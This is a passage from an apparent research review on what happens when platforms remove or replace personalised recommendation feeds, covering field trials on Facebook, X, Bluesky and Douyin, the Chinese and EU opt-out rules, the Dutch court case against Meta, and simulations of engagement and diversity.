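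The emergency changes could also have affected engagement. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company dropped the measures because they held back growth. If so, the control group's feed was less engaging than usual, and the trial underestimates how much less time people would spend on Facebook after losing their usual feed.

Michael Wagner, the project's appointed independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. Meta said it had been forthcoming. The random assignment was valid either way. The trial compares a chronological feed with the feed Facebook was running that autumn, and the dispute is about how far the result applies to other periods.

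### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a personalised feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues could therefore run a trial without the company's help, which they report in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They recruited active US users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the trial, about 85% said they had mostly or always used the assigned feed.

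Before the trial, 76% of participants had used the personalised feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching in either direction. Each figure in the table compares people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the same starting feed. Some effects are given in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much participants varied. An effect of 0.14 SD would move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

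| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement index | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on made people more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and to dislike Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how they felt about the other party. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of these changes in opinion.

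Switching the algorithmic feed off clearly did not have an equal and opposite political effect to switching it on. An equal and opposite effect would have changed the index of political views by about −0.12 SD, but the estimate was slightly positive. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance alone would produce such a large discrepancy less than 1% of the time.

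The trial supports an asymmetry in opinions, but its evidence for one in engagement is much weaker. The gain in engagement from switching X's algorithm on was more than twice the loss from switching it off, but chance could easily explain the difference, so the two effects may be the same size.

### What stays after the algorithm goes

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry in opinions partly to the accounts people follow. Using the personalised feed led some people to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. Posts from those accounts then also appear in the chronological feed. People who were switched from the personalised to the chronological feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

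To test this, the researchers used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. At the end of the trial, they looked at participants' chronological feeds, including those of people assigned to the personalised feed. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those moved to the personalised feed for the trial had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed than those who were not moved. No such difference existed before the trial. The estimate is imprecise because only 599 people used the extension at the end, and probably about 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

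Followed accounts are probably not the whole explanation. Only about one participant in ten followed any account that the researchers classified as conservative, so most people who were switched to the chronological feed had no such account to keep seeing. People may also keep opinions they formed over months of reading, such as scepticism about the war in Ukraine, after the posts stop.

The two groups might also have responded differently because their members differed. Users of the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and more likely to have a college degree. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for these and other measured differences, but they acknowledge that personality could still play a part. Someone who dislikes having software choose their posts might react strongly when it does.

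After a platform removes its recommendation algorithm, people still follow the accounts it introduced to them, so comparing their feeds before and after the removal will miss this part of the algorithm's influence.

### Three feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds for its users. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) built three such feeds and tested them over eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The participants were 2,000 Democratic and Republican Bluesky users, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*.

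One group had a feed ranked by predicted engagement, and another had a chronological feed. The third group had a feed that gave less prominence to people who post extremely often and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. The researchers called this third feed "diversified extremity" because they wanted to reduce the dominance of a small number of extreme users.

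The engagement-ranked feed contained about 37% more political content and moral outrage than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more afterwards. Replacing it with a chronological feed would therefore cut such content by about 27% before the election and 44% afterwards. People with the engagement-ranked feed also thought Bluesky users were more hostile to the other party.

The feeds made no significant difference to how much people posted, liked or shared. But this is weak evidence that a platform can remove engagement ranking without losing activity, because participants had agreed to use Bluesky in certain ways for eight weeks, and people who are required to use a platform are less likely to leave when the feed is dull. The peer review file for *Redesigning algorithms* shows that an early version of the plan required participants to log in twice a day and post, like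 or share something at least once. One referee pointed out that they could like the first post they saw and leave.

After the election, people with the diversified feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed did. Enjoyment is a useful measure because participants could not easily leave if they were bored. The result suggests that a platform can reduce toxic content without giving up ranking. But the engagement-ranked feed was the researchers' imitation of what large platforms use, and a company with more data and years of tuning could probably build one that people enjoy more.

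### More varied in some ways, less in others

In a chronological feed, an account's share of the posts depends on how often it posts:

$$p_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_j n_j}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of posts from account $i$, and the sum is over all the accounts a person follows. Suppose someone follows a newspaper that posts 40 times a day and nine friends who each post twice. The newspaper takes up 69% of the chronological feed, which has an entropy of 1.88 bits and is about as varied as a feed with 3.7 equally active accounts. A personalised feed split equally among all ten accounts would have an entropy of 3.32 bits, while one split equally between only the two friends whose posts the person usually likes would have an entropy of 1 bit. The chronological feed could therefore be more or less varied than the personalised one it replaces.

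On X, the extension data show how the balance between types of account differed in practice.

| Type of account | Personalised feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 11.3% | 26.7% |
| Political activists | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| Entertainment | 51.6% | 42.4% |
| Official accounts | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Other | 4.7% | 4.5% |

Entropy across these five types, calculated from the average shares, is 1.79 bits for the personalised feed and 1.92 bits for the chronological one. The chronological feed was more even mainly because it contained more than twice as much content from news outlets, which often post many times a day.

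Posts in X's chronological feed were also much less popular, with a median of 40 likes compared with 933 in the personalised feed. Removing the algorithm would probably spread attention over more posts and so raise aggregate diversity, although Gauthier and colleagues did not measure this directly.

However, a chronological feed makes it harder to find new sources because it leaves out the posts that X's personalised feed adds from accounts a user does not follow. Someone who follows only 30 football accounts will see posts from all 30, but little except football. If diversity is measured by how evenly posts are spread across accounts, this person's feed could become more diverse after the recommendations are removed, even though they lose their only regular exposure to other topics.

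Whether a chronological feed contains a wider range of topics depends on which topics the algorithm had promoted or demoted. Political content increased on Facebook when the chronological feed replaced the personalised one. On X, political posts made up 46.5% of the chronological feed and 50.2% of the personalised one, and Bluesky's chronological feed was also less political than its personalised one.

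### When only a few people lose the algorithm

According to Iyer's primer, Facebook had 208 million active US adult users whose politics it could estimate. The Facebook trial had roughly 23,000 participants, or about one for every 9,000 of those users, and only some of them lost the personalised feed. Nearly everyone those participants followed still had a personalised feed.

A participant's friend with a personalised feed might find an article there and reshare it, so that it appeared in the participant's chronological feed. If Facebook removed ranking for everyone, the friend might never find the article. The trial therefore probably understates how much unfamiliar content people would lose, and perhaps how much viral misinformation they would lose too. Creators might also change what they post over time.

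Participants also kept an audience, because Facebook's algorithm could still show their posts to friends, whose likes and replies would give them a reason to come back. If Facebook removed the algorithm for everyone, a post would quickly sink below newer ones in every friend's feed. People who posted at a quiet time of day might get no reply, and some would probably post less.

Other differences could make a permanent removal less harmful than a short trial. The employee behind Facebook's May 2018 presentation argued that ranking gives users little reason not to add a friend, because the algorithm hides posts from people with whom they have little in common. A follow list built this way makes a poor chronological feed. If the algorithm were permanently removed, people would have a reason to unfollow the most tiresome accounts and be more selective about adding new ones. Gauthier and colleagues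 found no significant change in the kinds of accounts people followed after seven weeks without X's algorithm, but people who expect to get it back have little reason to change whom they follow.

New users would start without enough accounts to fill a chronological feed. People in these trials already followed enough, and many had found some of them through recommendations. Someone who joined after a platform removed recommendations would have to find accounts to follow through search, friends and links from elsewhere, and might give up before the feed became interesting. A platform could measure this by giving a random group of newcomers only a chronological feed from the day they join.

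## Switches that users operate themselves under Chinese and EU law

People in China and the European Union have a legal right to turn off personalised recommendations on many large platforms. Because users choose whether to turn them off, their behaviour is a poor guide to the recommendations' effects. Researchers have found ways around this problem but have published few results so far.

### What the two laws require

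Four government bodies, including China's internet regulator, issued the country's rules on algorithmic recommendations in January 2022, according to China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022). The rules took effect on 1 March 2022. Article 17 requires companies to offer users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendations. When a user turns recommendations off, the company must immediately stop providing them.

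The switches were not always easy to find. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translation of a Chinese commentary on the new rules, describes trying the ones on Zhihu and on Alibaba's shopping app Taobao. The commentator worked in IT but still took a fair amount of time to find the switches in several major apps.

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each of their recommender systems that does not use profiling, which means the automated analysis of someone's personal data. Article 27(3) requires platforms to let users reach this choice directly and easily from the place where content is ranked, and Article 25 bans manipulative design. Platforms began adding the switches in summer 2023, according to EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026).

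*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that Article 38 also covers advertisements, because recommender systems choose them too. If a platform follows this reading, people who opt out get different advertisements as well as different posts, and a study of opting out would measure the combined effect.

### What people see after opting out

Neither law specifies the replacement feed, so platforms have chosen very different ones. TikTok's is based on popularity, and Techyes quotes the company as promising popular videos from the user's area and around the world. On Facebook and Instagram, Dutch users can choose a chronological feed of the accounts they follow, according to Bits of Freedom's *Meta implements and appeals court orders* (2026).

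EDRi, an association of digital rights groups, tested YouTube in February 2026 and found that users could avoid profiling only by turning off their watch history, which left the homepage blank. Turning it off took five steps on the website and seven in the Android app, and none of the steps mentioned that a version without profiling existed. The blank homepage then displayed a permanent prompt to turn the history back on, which took two clicks. EDRi was making a complaint to the Belgian regulator and had an interest in making the process look bad, but others can easily check the number of steps.

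| Platform | How to opt out | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok (EU) | Turn off personalisation | Popular videos, local and worldwide |
| Facebook and Instagram (Netherlands) | Choose the other feed | Posts from followed accounts, newest first |
| LinkedIn | Choose "Most recent first" above the feed | Newest posts first |
| YouTube | Turn off watch history in the account settings | Blank homepage, with suggestions still beside each video |

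YouTube is a rare example of a platform that removes recommendations from its homepage without replacing them when users opt out. But these users also lose their viewing record, and they still get suggestions when they play a video, though EDRi presumes these do not use profiling. If they watch less, any of these changes could be the cause.

### How many people use the switches

There seem to be no published figures on how many people use the switches or how long they stay opted out. Platforms may include some in their transparency and risk reports, but the European Commission was still looking for better information in August 2025. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes a Commission call for bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to recommendations without profiling.

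*Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) reports a late 2022 survey in which 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were asked which kind of feed they would prefer.

| Preferred feed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Recommendations based on what they had watched or read before | 37.8% |
| Recommendations based on the choices of similar users | 18.1% |
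| Random content | 19.4% |
| Don't know | 24.7% |

The 19.4% is probably well above the share who would find a switch and leave it on, because ticking a box in a survey takes little effort and the respondents did not have to live with a random feed. But some people who dislike random content would like a chronological feed, which the survey did not offer.

The result also depends on what people are asked. People vs Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* describes a YouGov poll that the campaign used to argue for turning profiling off by default. People can support a rule for platforms in general without wanting to change their own feed.

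Experience with other optional tools suggests that few people will use the switches. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature that encouraged them to take a break, according to *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report from KGI, a Georgetown University institute. TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%, and a company that sets such limits has little reason to encourage people to opt out.

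*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, describes participants who turned personalisation off and later turned it back on because the non-personalised feed was much less relevant and engaging.

Even good figures on how long people stay opted out could be misleading, because a short stay on the chronological feed could reflect the app's design instead of the user's preference. Until January 2026, for example, Facebook and Instagram put Dutch users back on the personalised feed each time they reopened the app.

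### Why people who opt out are a poor comparison

Suppose 50 of an app's 1,000 users turn off personalisation on 1 January, as part of a New Year's resolution to spend less time on their phones. They would have cut their use from 40 minutes a day to 30 even with the personalised feed. The duller feed cuts it by another five. (The numbers are invented.)

| | December | January | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
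| 50 people who opt out | 40 minutes | 25 minutes | −15 |
| 950 people who do not | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 0 |

Comparing the two groups in January would give an effect of −35 minutes. Difference-in-differences would give −15, still three times the true effect of −5, because it includes the effect of the resolution.

Diversity has the same problem. Someone who opts out because they have become curious about new subjects would probably have read more widely anyway.

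The six-country survey gives some evidence that people who want to opt out trust social media less, worry more about privacy and use platforms on fewer days than other users. Based on its estimates, someone who used the platforms every day would have about 35% lower odds of choosing the random feed than an otherwise similar person who never used them.

Even a correct estimate for the 50 people in the example would be a poor guide to what would happen if the app removed personalisation for everyone. The other 950 kept the feed, perhaps because they like it more, so they might miss it more.

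### Paying people to do without Douyin's algorithm

Researchers can solve the problem by choosing at random who turns personalisation off. A team including researchers from Peking University did this in 2022 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The trial's registration, *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao et al., 2022), describes three groups of about 75 people. One group used Douyin as usual, one logged out for four weeks to stop the algorithm from working, and one stopped using the app.

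*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), a seminar abstract that appears to describe the same trial, reports the results but not the effect sizes. After the four weeks, people who had logged out used Douyin significantly less than the control group. They also said they worked or studied more efficiently and had a more negative view of the app. People who had given up Douyin altogether showed no significant change in use afterwards.

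Use may have been lower because a month of dull videos had made Douyin less appealing, while people who spent the month without the app thought no worse of it. A less likely explanation is that Douyin's recommendations had become worse after four weeks without new data, since the people who gave up the app had not supplied any data either and their use did not change.

This is still weak evidence. With 75 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation, so its finding of no change in political polarisation rules out only large effects. The researchers registered the trial after the four weeks had ended, so the registration can't show that they chose their outcomes in advance. Logging out is also a bigger change than using the switch in the app, since people presumably lose access to the accounts they follow.

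The researchers planned a similar experiment for December 2024 to January 2025. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes the plan. A program would check eight times a day whether participants had logged in, and those who followed their instructions would earn an extra 10 yuan a week. Participants would also send in their phones' records of time spent on each app, which include time on Douyin as a guest and would show whether people moved to other apps. The researchers do not seem to have released the results.

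Other researchers have asked people to use the actual switches. *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference* (Gong, Li and Zhang, 2025) reports experiments with roughly 500 students at Chinese universities, some of whom turned off recommendations on their short-video apps. Turning off recommendations made men more patient when choosing between money now and money later, but had no effect on women. This result is not direct evidence about engagement, but the study shows that experiments with the switches are practical. *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a similar two-week trial with 700 people but does not give results.

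None of these descriptions lists the variety of videos people watched as an outcome, so the trials will probably add little evidence on diversity, though they may eventually provide good estimates of engagement.

### Encouraging people to opt out

The effects of opting out may differ between people who are paid to do it and people who choose to. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a registered experiment that leaves the choice to users. The researchers planned to divide 1,200 Douyin users into three equal groups. One would read that turning off personalisation can reduce overuse, another that it can broaden their sources of information, and the third would read something irrelevant. A week later, the first two groups would swap messages.

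Participants would send screenshots of their settings, and a final survey four weeks after the main experiment would help show how many had turned personalisation back on. This could provide the missing figures on how long people stay opted out, but the registration page has no results.

The experiment is better suited to measuring how many people opt out than how the feed affects their use. Suppose the messages raise the share of people who opt out from 5% to 15%. With 400 people in each group, the smallest difference in average use that the researchers could reliably detect is about 0.2 standard deviations. Only one person in ten would have opted out because of the messages, so the effect on those people would have to be very large, about two standard deviations, to produce that difference. Adjusting for people's earlier use would help, but probably not enough.

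The messages could also affect use directly. Someone who reads that Douyin's algorithm encourages overuse may spend less time on the app without using the switch. The calculation would wrongly attribute that reduction to the people who opted out. The message about broader information is less likely to cause this problem, so the first week's results for the group that received it would be the most useful.

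### The Dutch ruling against Meta

A Dutch court case has created a natural experiment with far more people. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group in the Netherlands, sued Meta over how hard it was to keep a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram. Instagram hid the option behind its logo and Facebook put it in a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*.

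On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken the DSA. The court held that making people choose again every time they reopened the app tired them out and infringed their autonomy (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). It ordered Meta to preserve users' choices and gave it two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

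The Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta says it changed the apps on 6 January 2026 for all but about 4% of users, who would have to wait until mid-March because of technical problems. These dates come from the court's judgment of 10 March, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), which upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that the case was still pending and that Meta now seemed to be complying with all the orders.

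According to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA*, Meta changed the apps only in the Netherlands. Users elsewhere in the EU could therefore serve as a comparison group, but no study of the change seems to have appeared yet.

### What a Dutch study could measure

Researchers could compare all Dutch users, including those who ignored the new option, with all users in a country such as Belgium. This avoids comparing people who opt out with people who do not. If Meta provided data on how much people used each feed, the effect of the chronological feed would be

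$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\Delta Y_{\text{NL}} - \Delta Y_{\text{BE}}}{\Delta S_{\text{NL}} - \Delta S_{\text{BE}}}$$

where $\Delta Y$ is the change in average daily use and $\Delta S$ is the change in the share of visits that people spend on the chronological feed. If that share rose by three percentage points more in the Netherlands and average use fell by 0.3 minutes more, the estimated effect of moving entirely to the chronological feed would be −0.3 ÷ 0.03, or −10 minutes a day.

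The 0.3-minute difference is weak evidence because bad weather or a sports tournament could easily make Dutch and Belgian habits diverge by more than that. Researchers could check by running the same analysis on each of the other 26 EU countries as if Meta had changed the apps there. If the Dutch change were the most extreme of the 27, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 4%, assuming every country was equally likely to rank first.

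A baseline that ended in August, before the lawsuit, would avoid most of the distortion from the Dutch election and the court ruling. The parliamentary election on 29 October 2025 probably increased political posting in the Netherlands, and the ruling may have led some people to look for the chronological feed before the apps changed.

The 4% of users who kept the old version for two more months live in the same country as those who switched to the new one, but they may not be a better comparison group, because Meta has not said that it chose them at random. If it kept the old version on phones where the new one caused problems, those users might own older phones and use the apps differently. Bits of Freedom found that Meta often showed different groups different versions of the interface, apparently to see which worked best. Meta may therefore have randomised evidence on how the design affects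 the number of people who switch.

To measure diversity, researchers would need to know which posts people saw. Dutch and Belgian volunteers could share this information, but if only 3% of them switched to the chronological feed, a group of 2,000 Dutch volunteers would include just 60 who had switched. It might be better to recruit Dutch volunteers and encourage a random half to try the chronological feed, since the app would now remember their choice.

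Researchers may soon lose the chance to compare countries. In May 2026, Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened two investigations into whether Meta's design prevents people from choosing a feed without profiling (*Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). If Meta extends the Dutch design to the rest of the EU, researchers will lose their comparison group but gain a second change to study. If Meta wins in the Dutch Supreme Court, it could restore the old design in the Netherlands, and researchers could see whether people used to the chronological feed kept choosing it every time they opened the app.

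## Why a result from one platform may not hold on another

A chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but the X trial found no clear drop in engagement when people lost the personalised feed. Differences between the trials could explain some of this contrast. But platforms also differ in how people find content, what the algorithm is designed to optimise and who the users are, and any of these can change the effect of removing a feature.

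### How much use a platform could lose

The loss depends mainly on how much use passes through the feature and how easily people can find the same things in other ways. A simple formula combines the two:

$$L = f\,(1 - r)$$

Here $L$ is the share of all use that the platform loses, $f$ is the share of use that comes through the feature, and $r$ is the share of that use recovered by other routes, such as subscriptions, search and links.

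Suppose a forum's members find 40% of what they read through a recommendation feed. If the forum removes the feed and members recover 75% of that reading by searching or opening communities they have already joined, their total reading falls by 10% (0.40 × 0.25). Now suppose a video app's users find 90% of what they watch through the feed and recover only 20% of it after the feed is removed. Their total viewing falls by 72% (0.90 × 0.80).

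A platform can usually read $f$ from its own records, but $r$ is much harder to estimate because most of the recovery happens after the feature is removed. A high $f$ alone doesn't show how much engagement a platform would lose. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, repeats a figure from a company blog that recommendations account for 70% of watch time on YouTube. Even if that is right, removing them could reduce watch time by anything from almost nothing to 70%. The Amazon upper-bound argument is in effect a claim about $r$, that shoppers would recover at least three-quarters of their clicks on recommendations.

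Screen layout affects $f$. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that full-screen video apps play each recommended video automatically, so users consider every one at least briefly. Amazon shoppers, by contrast, can ignore the suggestions completely.

Applying the formula separately to large and small communities also gives a rough prediction for diversity. Suppose a large community gets 80 visits a day and a small one gets 20, with 40% of each community's visits coming from a feed. If the large community recovers 75% of its feed visits after the feed is removed and the small one recovers 25%, they end up with 72 and 14 visits a day. The large community's share rises from 80% to about 84%. Something similar happened when Google News closed in Spain, because readers already knew the front pages of the big newspapers.

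The formula's most serious omission is what replaces the recommendations. On the Indian short-video platform, people hardly used search, so the formula would predict the loss of nearly everything they reached through the feed. Time spent fell by only 35%, because the random posts that replaced recommendations were good enough to keep many people watching. The replacement can be included in $r$ as another route, but the resulting number applies only to that replacement.

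The formula also assumes that people use the rest of the platform as much as before. If the forum is duller without its feed and members use the rest of it 10% less, the remaining 90% of use shrinks to 81%, and the loss grows from 10% to 19%. The loss could shrink over time if members join more communities to replace the feed.

Even two platforms with the same $f$ and $r$ could get different results if their users differ. On the German news site, the algorithm got more clicks than the editor only among regular readers, so a site with the same software and a larger share of regular readers would lose more clicks by going back to an editor.

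### A simulation in which ranking made no difference

Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, argue that ranking matters less on platforms that confine posts to communities. They simulated 10,000 users posting, resharing and liking messages on four kinds of platform. Messages on the Reddit-like platform reached only members of the subreddits they were posted to, while any message on the TikTok-like platform could reach everyone. The Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms fell between these two in how far messages could spread.

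The researchers compared a chronological order with a popularity order that put the most reshared messages first.

| Simulated platform | Messages seen by anyone, chronological | Messages seen by anyone, popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Facebook-like | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Twitter-like | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| TikTok-like | 16.9% | 0.2% |

In this model, replacing a popularity feed with a chronological one would spread attention over far more messages on a platform like TikTok. On a platform like Reddit, the switch made no detectable difference to any outcome that Saeed and colleagues measured.

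The simulation is very weak evidence about real Reddit users, because reordering posts can't matter much when a feed contains only one or two. The 10,000 simulated users had only 2,000 subreddit memberships between them, so at least 8,000 belonged to no subreddit. Each run lasted 10,000 turns, an average of one per user. Users saw about 36 of the roughly 4,460 messages in a run.

The simulated Reddit also had no moderators, no r/popular and no posts from communities that users had not joined. Neither ranking rule was personalised, so the simulation can't show what happens when a platform removes personalisation. Moehring's study of post positions showed that real Reddit users do respond to ranking.

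The TikTok result is probably exaggerated too. The popularity rule ignored the age of messages, so the first ones to become popular stayed at the top and shut out later ones. Real popularity feeds usually push old posts down, as Reddit's published formula did.

It is still plausible that an algorithm has more influence when it can choose from everything on a platform than when it can only reorder posts from a few communities. If so, Reddit became more dependent on its algorithm when it added recommended communities to the home feed, and studies of the older feed may understate the effect of removing recommendations now.

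### The same ranking on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers recruited 9,386 people in the United States and used a browser extension to change feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. Each treated participant had the same ranking on all three platforms, while the control group kept the platforms' usual rankings. This design allows a much more reliable comparison of the platforms than separate trials from different years, although not everyone used all three.

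The table shows what happened with the ranking that moved constructive posts and comments up and insulting or outraged ones down.

| Platform | Average active time per day | Change | Change as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 5.6 minutes | −0.37 minutes | −7% |
| Reddit | 1.8 minutes | −0.22 minutes | −12% |
| X | 3.0 minutes | +0.48 minutes | +16% |

A company that had tested this ranking only on Facebook would have wrongly predicted its effect on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that one can't assume every platform's existing algorithm already maximizes the time users spend there. X's algorithm may have been designed for a different goal, or it may have been less effective.

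The extension changed all three feeds at once, so another possible explanation is that people who found Facebook and Reddit less interesting moved some of their time to X. Total time on the three platforms did not clearly change, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, X might have gained less, or nothing, as the only platform to adopt the ranking.

The result for X also depended on the ranking used. A different ranking replaced political posts with ones that a language model judged valuable to both Republicans and Democrats. It reduced time on X by about half a minute a day and had no clear effect on the other two platforms. So these results don't show that X users generally like less divisive feeds.

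On Reddit, the result also depended on the measure of engagement. The ranking that cut active time by 12% increased likes, shares and similar actions by about 23%, from an average of only 0.27 a day.

The paper describes its headline changes in active time as averages over all five rankings tested, but they match the results for only two, so the figures for individual rankings are safer to use. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. The participants were also unusual, since fewer than 4% of the people who completed the screening survey ended up in the study, and 62% leaned towards the Democrats.

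### Algorithms that learn from the test

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms used videos by 28 celebrities to tell viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a random group of users, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

The campaign backfired. During the campaign week, the group with the boosted reminders had 14.75% more late-night use and 2.18% more total use. Its late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

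Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it. In their view, users' reactions to the reminders revealed this interest, and the algorithm then adjusted their feeds. The share of gaming videos in feeds rose by about 4% and stayed at that level for the next eight weeks. Categories that celebrity fans had often seen before the campaign generally gained the most.

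The researchers infer the learning from these patterns, but other explanations are possible. The reminders may have worked as advertisements for celebrities, and the algorithm may have followed a real change in people's tastes. In nearly every category, people also watched a larger share of the videos that the feed offered them, which could mean better matching or greater interest. Celebrity entertainment itself gained less than gaming, which counts slightly against the learning explanation.

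The effect is also surprisingly large. Only about 16% of the group saw a reminder because of the boost, which implies that late-night use among those people rose by about 93%. It's hard to believe that one short video did this, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on its size.

Removing a feed temporarily could have lasting effects if the algorithm learns from what people do while it is off, such as searching and opening their subscriptions. A researcher who switches a feature off for a week therefore can't assume that the feed will be the same when it returns. A small test may not show what a complete removal would do, because the algorithm keeps learning from the millions of people who still have the feature, and a complete removal would cut off that data.

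### When the sign on diversity depends on the comparison

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) found in a simulation that the length of a study also matters for diversity. They simulated two years of consumption using real purchases from Amazon and listening records from the music service Last.fm. Users followed recommendations between 0% and 100% of the time, and the recommender retrained every month on their choices.

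At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often generally spread their consumption more evenly. The difference was slight for shopping and clear for music. But consumption became less even over time for all users, however often they followed recommendations, including those who never did.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Users who ignore recommendations | 0.40 | 0.60 |
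| Users who follow recommendations | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The Gini coefficient of users who follow recommendations rises by 0.20, so a researcher who tracks only those users will conclude that recommendations narrow people's choices. Comparing the two groups at the end leads to the opposite conclusion, because the coefficient is 0.10 lower among users who follow recommendations.

Barlacchi and colleagues call the apparent increase in individual diversity illusory. That seems too strong, because diversity also fell among users who ignored recommendations, and following recommendations can't have caused that decline. Comparing the groups at the same moment isolates the effect better, for the same reason that a randomised experiment has a control group. Some of the general decline may come from the model itself, in which people who choose for themselves often return to things they have consumed before.

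Each user's Gini coefficient also leaves out items that the user has never consumed, so the simulation is better evidence about repetition than about how widely people explore.

The effect on aggregate diversity differed between the Amazon and Last.fm datasets, even though the researchers used the same eight recommenders on both. With the Amazon data, greater reliance on recommendations usually concentrated purchases on fewer items. For one recommender, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. With the Last.fm data, the changes were mild. Knowing which recommender a platform uses is evidently not enough to predict how it will affect diversity there.

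### Creators who change what they make

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) gives two reasons why ordinary platform experiments tend to miss how creators respond. Platforms can't easily assign creators to separate versions of the algorithm, and creators often take time to adapt. Most experiments assign viewers, who react to a new feed straight away.

Zeng and colleagues observed some of the response because many users of short-video platforms both watch and post. For eight days in January 2021, a large platform stopped recommending some of its most popular creators, less than 0.05% of all creators, to 10% of users. Those users spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos. The researchers' explanation is that seeing very popular creators makes people feel they can't compete.

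A test that measured only watch time would have found only a loss. But the experiment can't show the effect of making the change for everyone. The excluded creators could still reach about 90% of users, so they had little reason to post less or leave, and the extra uploads came from only a tenth of users. A complete change could eventually lead to many more ordinary videos and fewer of the most popular ones.

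*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment with 4.9 million users in which Twitter made some users' posts more prominent for two weeks. For each extra like, reply or repost, the average user spent about eight more seconds on Twitter over the following two weeks. The most responsive 1% spent more than two extra minutes each. Users also posted more, although most people's behaviour barely changed.

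Twitter could not get the same benefit by boosting everyone because, as Mummalaneni and colleagues explain, giving every post the same boost leaves the order of the feed unchanged. Removing a ranking algorithm also shifts attention from some people to others. Whether posting rises overall depends on who gains attention and how strongly they respond.

Creators' motives affect whether these results carry over. *Digital Content Creation*, a theoretical study, considers platforms that share advertising revenue with creators, so changing recommendations also changes creators' pay. Most people who post on Reddit are unpaid, so they may care less about losing an audience, or may stop posting when nobody replies.

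### Borrowing results or running new tests

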